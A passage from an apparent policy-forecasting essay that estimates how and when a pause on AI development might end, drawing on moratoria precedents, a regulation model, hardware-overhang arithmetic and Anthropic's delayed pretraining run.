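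The polls suggest that older people would not be a natural bloc against a pause. In May, people aged 65 or over were the most likely to say that AI was moving too fast. Bostrom acknowledges this possibility, noting that people may doubt the promised benefits or care more about their grandchildren than about themselves.

Patient groups would be more likely to win an exemption for medical AI than to end a pause. If a pause lasted two years, the chance of such an exemption would be perhaps 60%, partly because politicians would lose little by granting it. Congress could then tell witnesses that it had dealt with their complaint, as President Bush tried to do with his tissue bank. Patient groups would be a more serious threat to the pause itself if a patient could name a drug that researchers had already designed with a restricted model and could not finish without it. The witnesses of 1991 could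 point to a treatment, whereas most of the cures people expect from AI do not exist yet.

### Expiry dates and pauses that never end

Switzerland let its nuclear moratorium expire but keeps renewing its moratorium on GM crops, partly because only the nuclear one had rules ready to replace it. If Congress passed a one-year pause on AI, there would be about an even chance of renewal at the first deadline. AI Impacts expects legislators to extend temporary bans, because the coalition that won the ban still exists and the industry that opposed it has less money. But AI companies would lose less influence than this suggests, since they could keep selling their existing models. As in Switzerland, renewal would be more likely without replacement rules, for example if no agency had published a draft three months before the deadline.

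*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to avoid fixed pauses. In its model, a regulator oversees a company that cares too little about the harm its technology might do. People learn about the technology both by using it more and by waiting, and nobody can undo an expansion. If the regulator can't bind itself in advance, the best policy it would still want to keep later is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can expand in each period that the regulator adjusts as it learns.

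Other policies can break down because the regulator learns something new or because the company changes its behaviour in the hope of easier rules. A pause with a fixed date is vulnerable to both. But the model has only one company and no foreign rival, so it leaves out competition, the pressure most likely to end a real pause. Amodei's waiting period, which an agency could lengthen, is closer to an adaptive limit than a general pause would be.

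Under a verified agreement, the bigger question is whether the pause would end at all. The moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea became a permanent ban, and Bostrom describes how an AI pause could also become permanent. People may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Even if their preferences were consistent, the healthy middle-aged people in charge might always prefer to wait a few decades, and so might their successors. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but it would be less of a safeguard if an international body controlled the timing. The 18% in the table reflects that possibility, and would be higher if governments did not change leaders and develop new suspicions over ten years.

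### The jump that might follow a pause

Bostrom lists a hardware overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, because progress in chips and methods during the pause could make AI advance explosively once developers resumed. Fear of an overhang could also affect when the pause ended.

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of other technologies and found only one near-example of a technology catching up to its old trend after an interruption. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the land speed record in 1939, while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also made rapid gains after pauses, but technical obstacles had caused those pauses, so they are not precedents for a ban.

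AI Impacts offers some reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift bans completely, and a ban drives away investors and skilled staff. A ban also reduces demand for the equipment the technology uses, so the equipment improves more slowly. This last reason is weaker for AI than it was when AI Impacts did its search in 2023. Companies now need huge numbers of chips to run models for customers, so they would keep buying chips during a pause on training and could later switch many of them to training.

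A simple example shows the possible scale. Suppose that the chips available for training double each year during a two-year pause, and that better methods make each chip three times as effective each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite:

increase in effective computing power = (2 × 3)^2 = 36 times

The danger is that, after a pause, developers might take one large step to a total they would otherwise have reached in several, leaving researchers no intermediate models to study. AI Impacts looked for jumps in performance, so its graphs would not show a burst of activity like the Soviet test series of 1961.

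The chance of a clear jump above the earlier trend would be about 10% after a domestic pause of less than a year, about 40% after a three-year agreement that let chip production and research into methods continue, and perhaps 15% if that agreement limited both, as the draft treaty would. Governments could reduce the risk by raising the training limit in stages. During a pause, deliveries of new chips to AI developers would show whether this risk was growing.

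### What would change these estimates

If Chinese companies joined a domestic American pause, even informally, the chance of a rival's progress ending it would fall from 45% to about 30%, and the pause would probably last longer. For a verified agreement, a year of inspections without a serious dispute would lower the same chance from 35% to about 25%. Faster AI research would raise these chances. If AI systems could turn a lead of a few weeks into a decisive one, leaders would have to respond to suspicions before anyone could check them.

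A deadly accident involving AI would make a pause last longer, as the Fukushima accident did for bans on nuclear power. If the accident came after a pause had ended, governments might well reinstate the pause. A reliable way to predict how more capable models would behave would do the most to make the safety route more likely. If researchers correctly predicted the failures of several new models before anyone trained them, the chance that an accepted method would end a verified agreement could double to about 30%.

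Anthropic's delay of a pretraining run is a small, early test of these forecasts. The run has about a 70% chance of starting by the end of January 2027 and about a 90% chance by the end of March, because Anthropic set its own condition, can decide alone that it has made enough progress, and has rivals close behind. A longer delay would suggest that a company can resist competition for longer than these forecasts assume. If Anthropic starts on time, it will matter whether it publishes the standard that its safety and security work had to meet.
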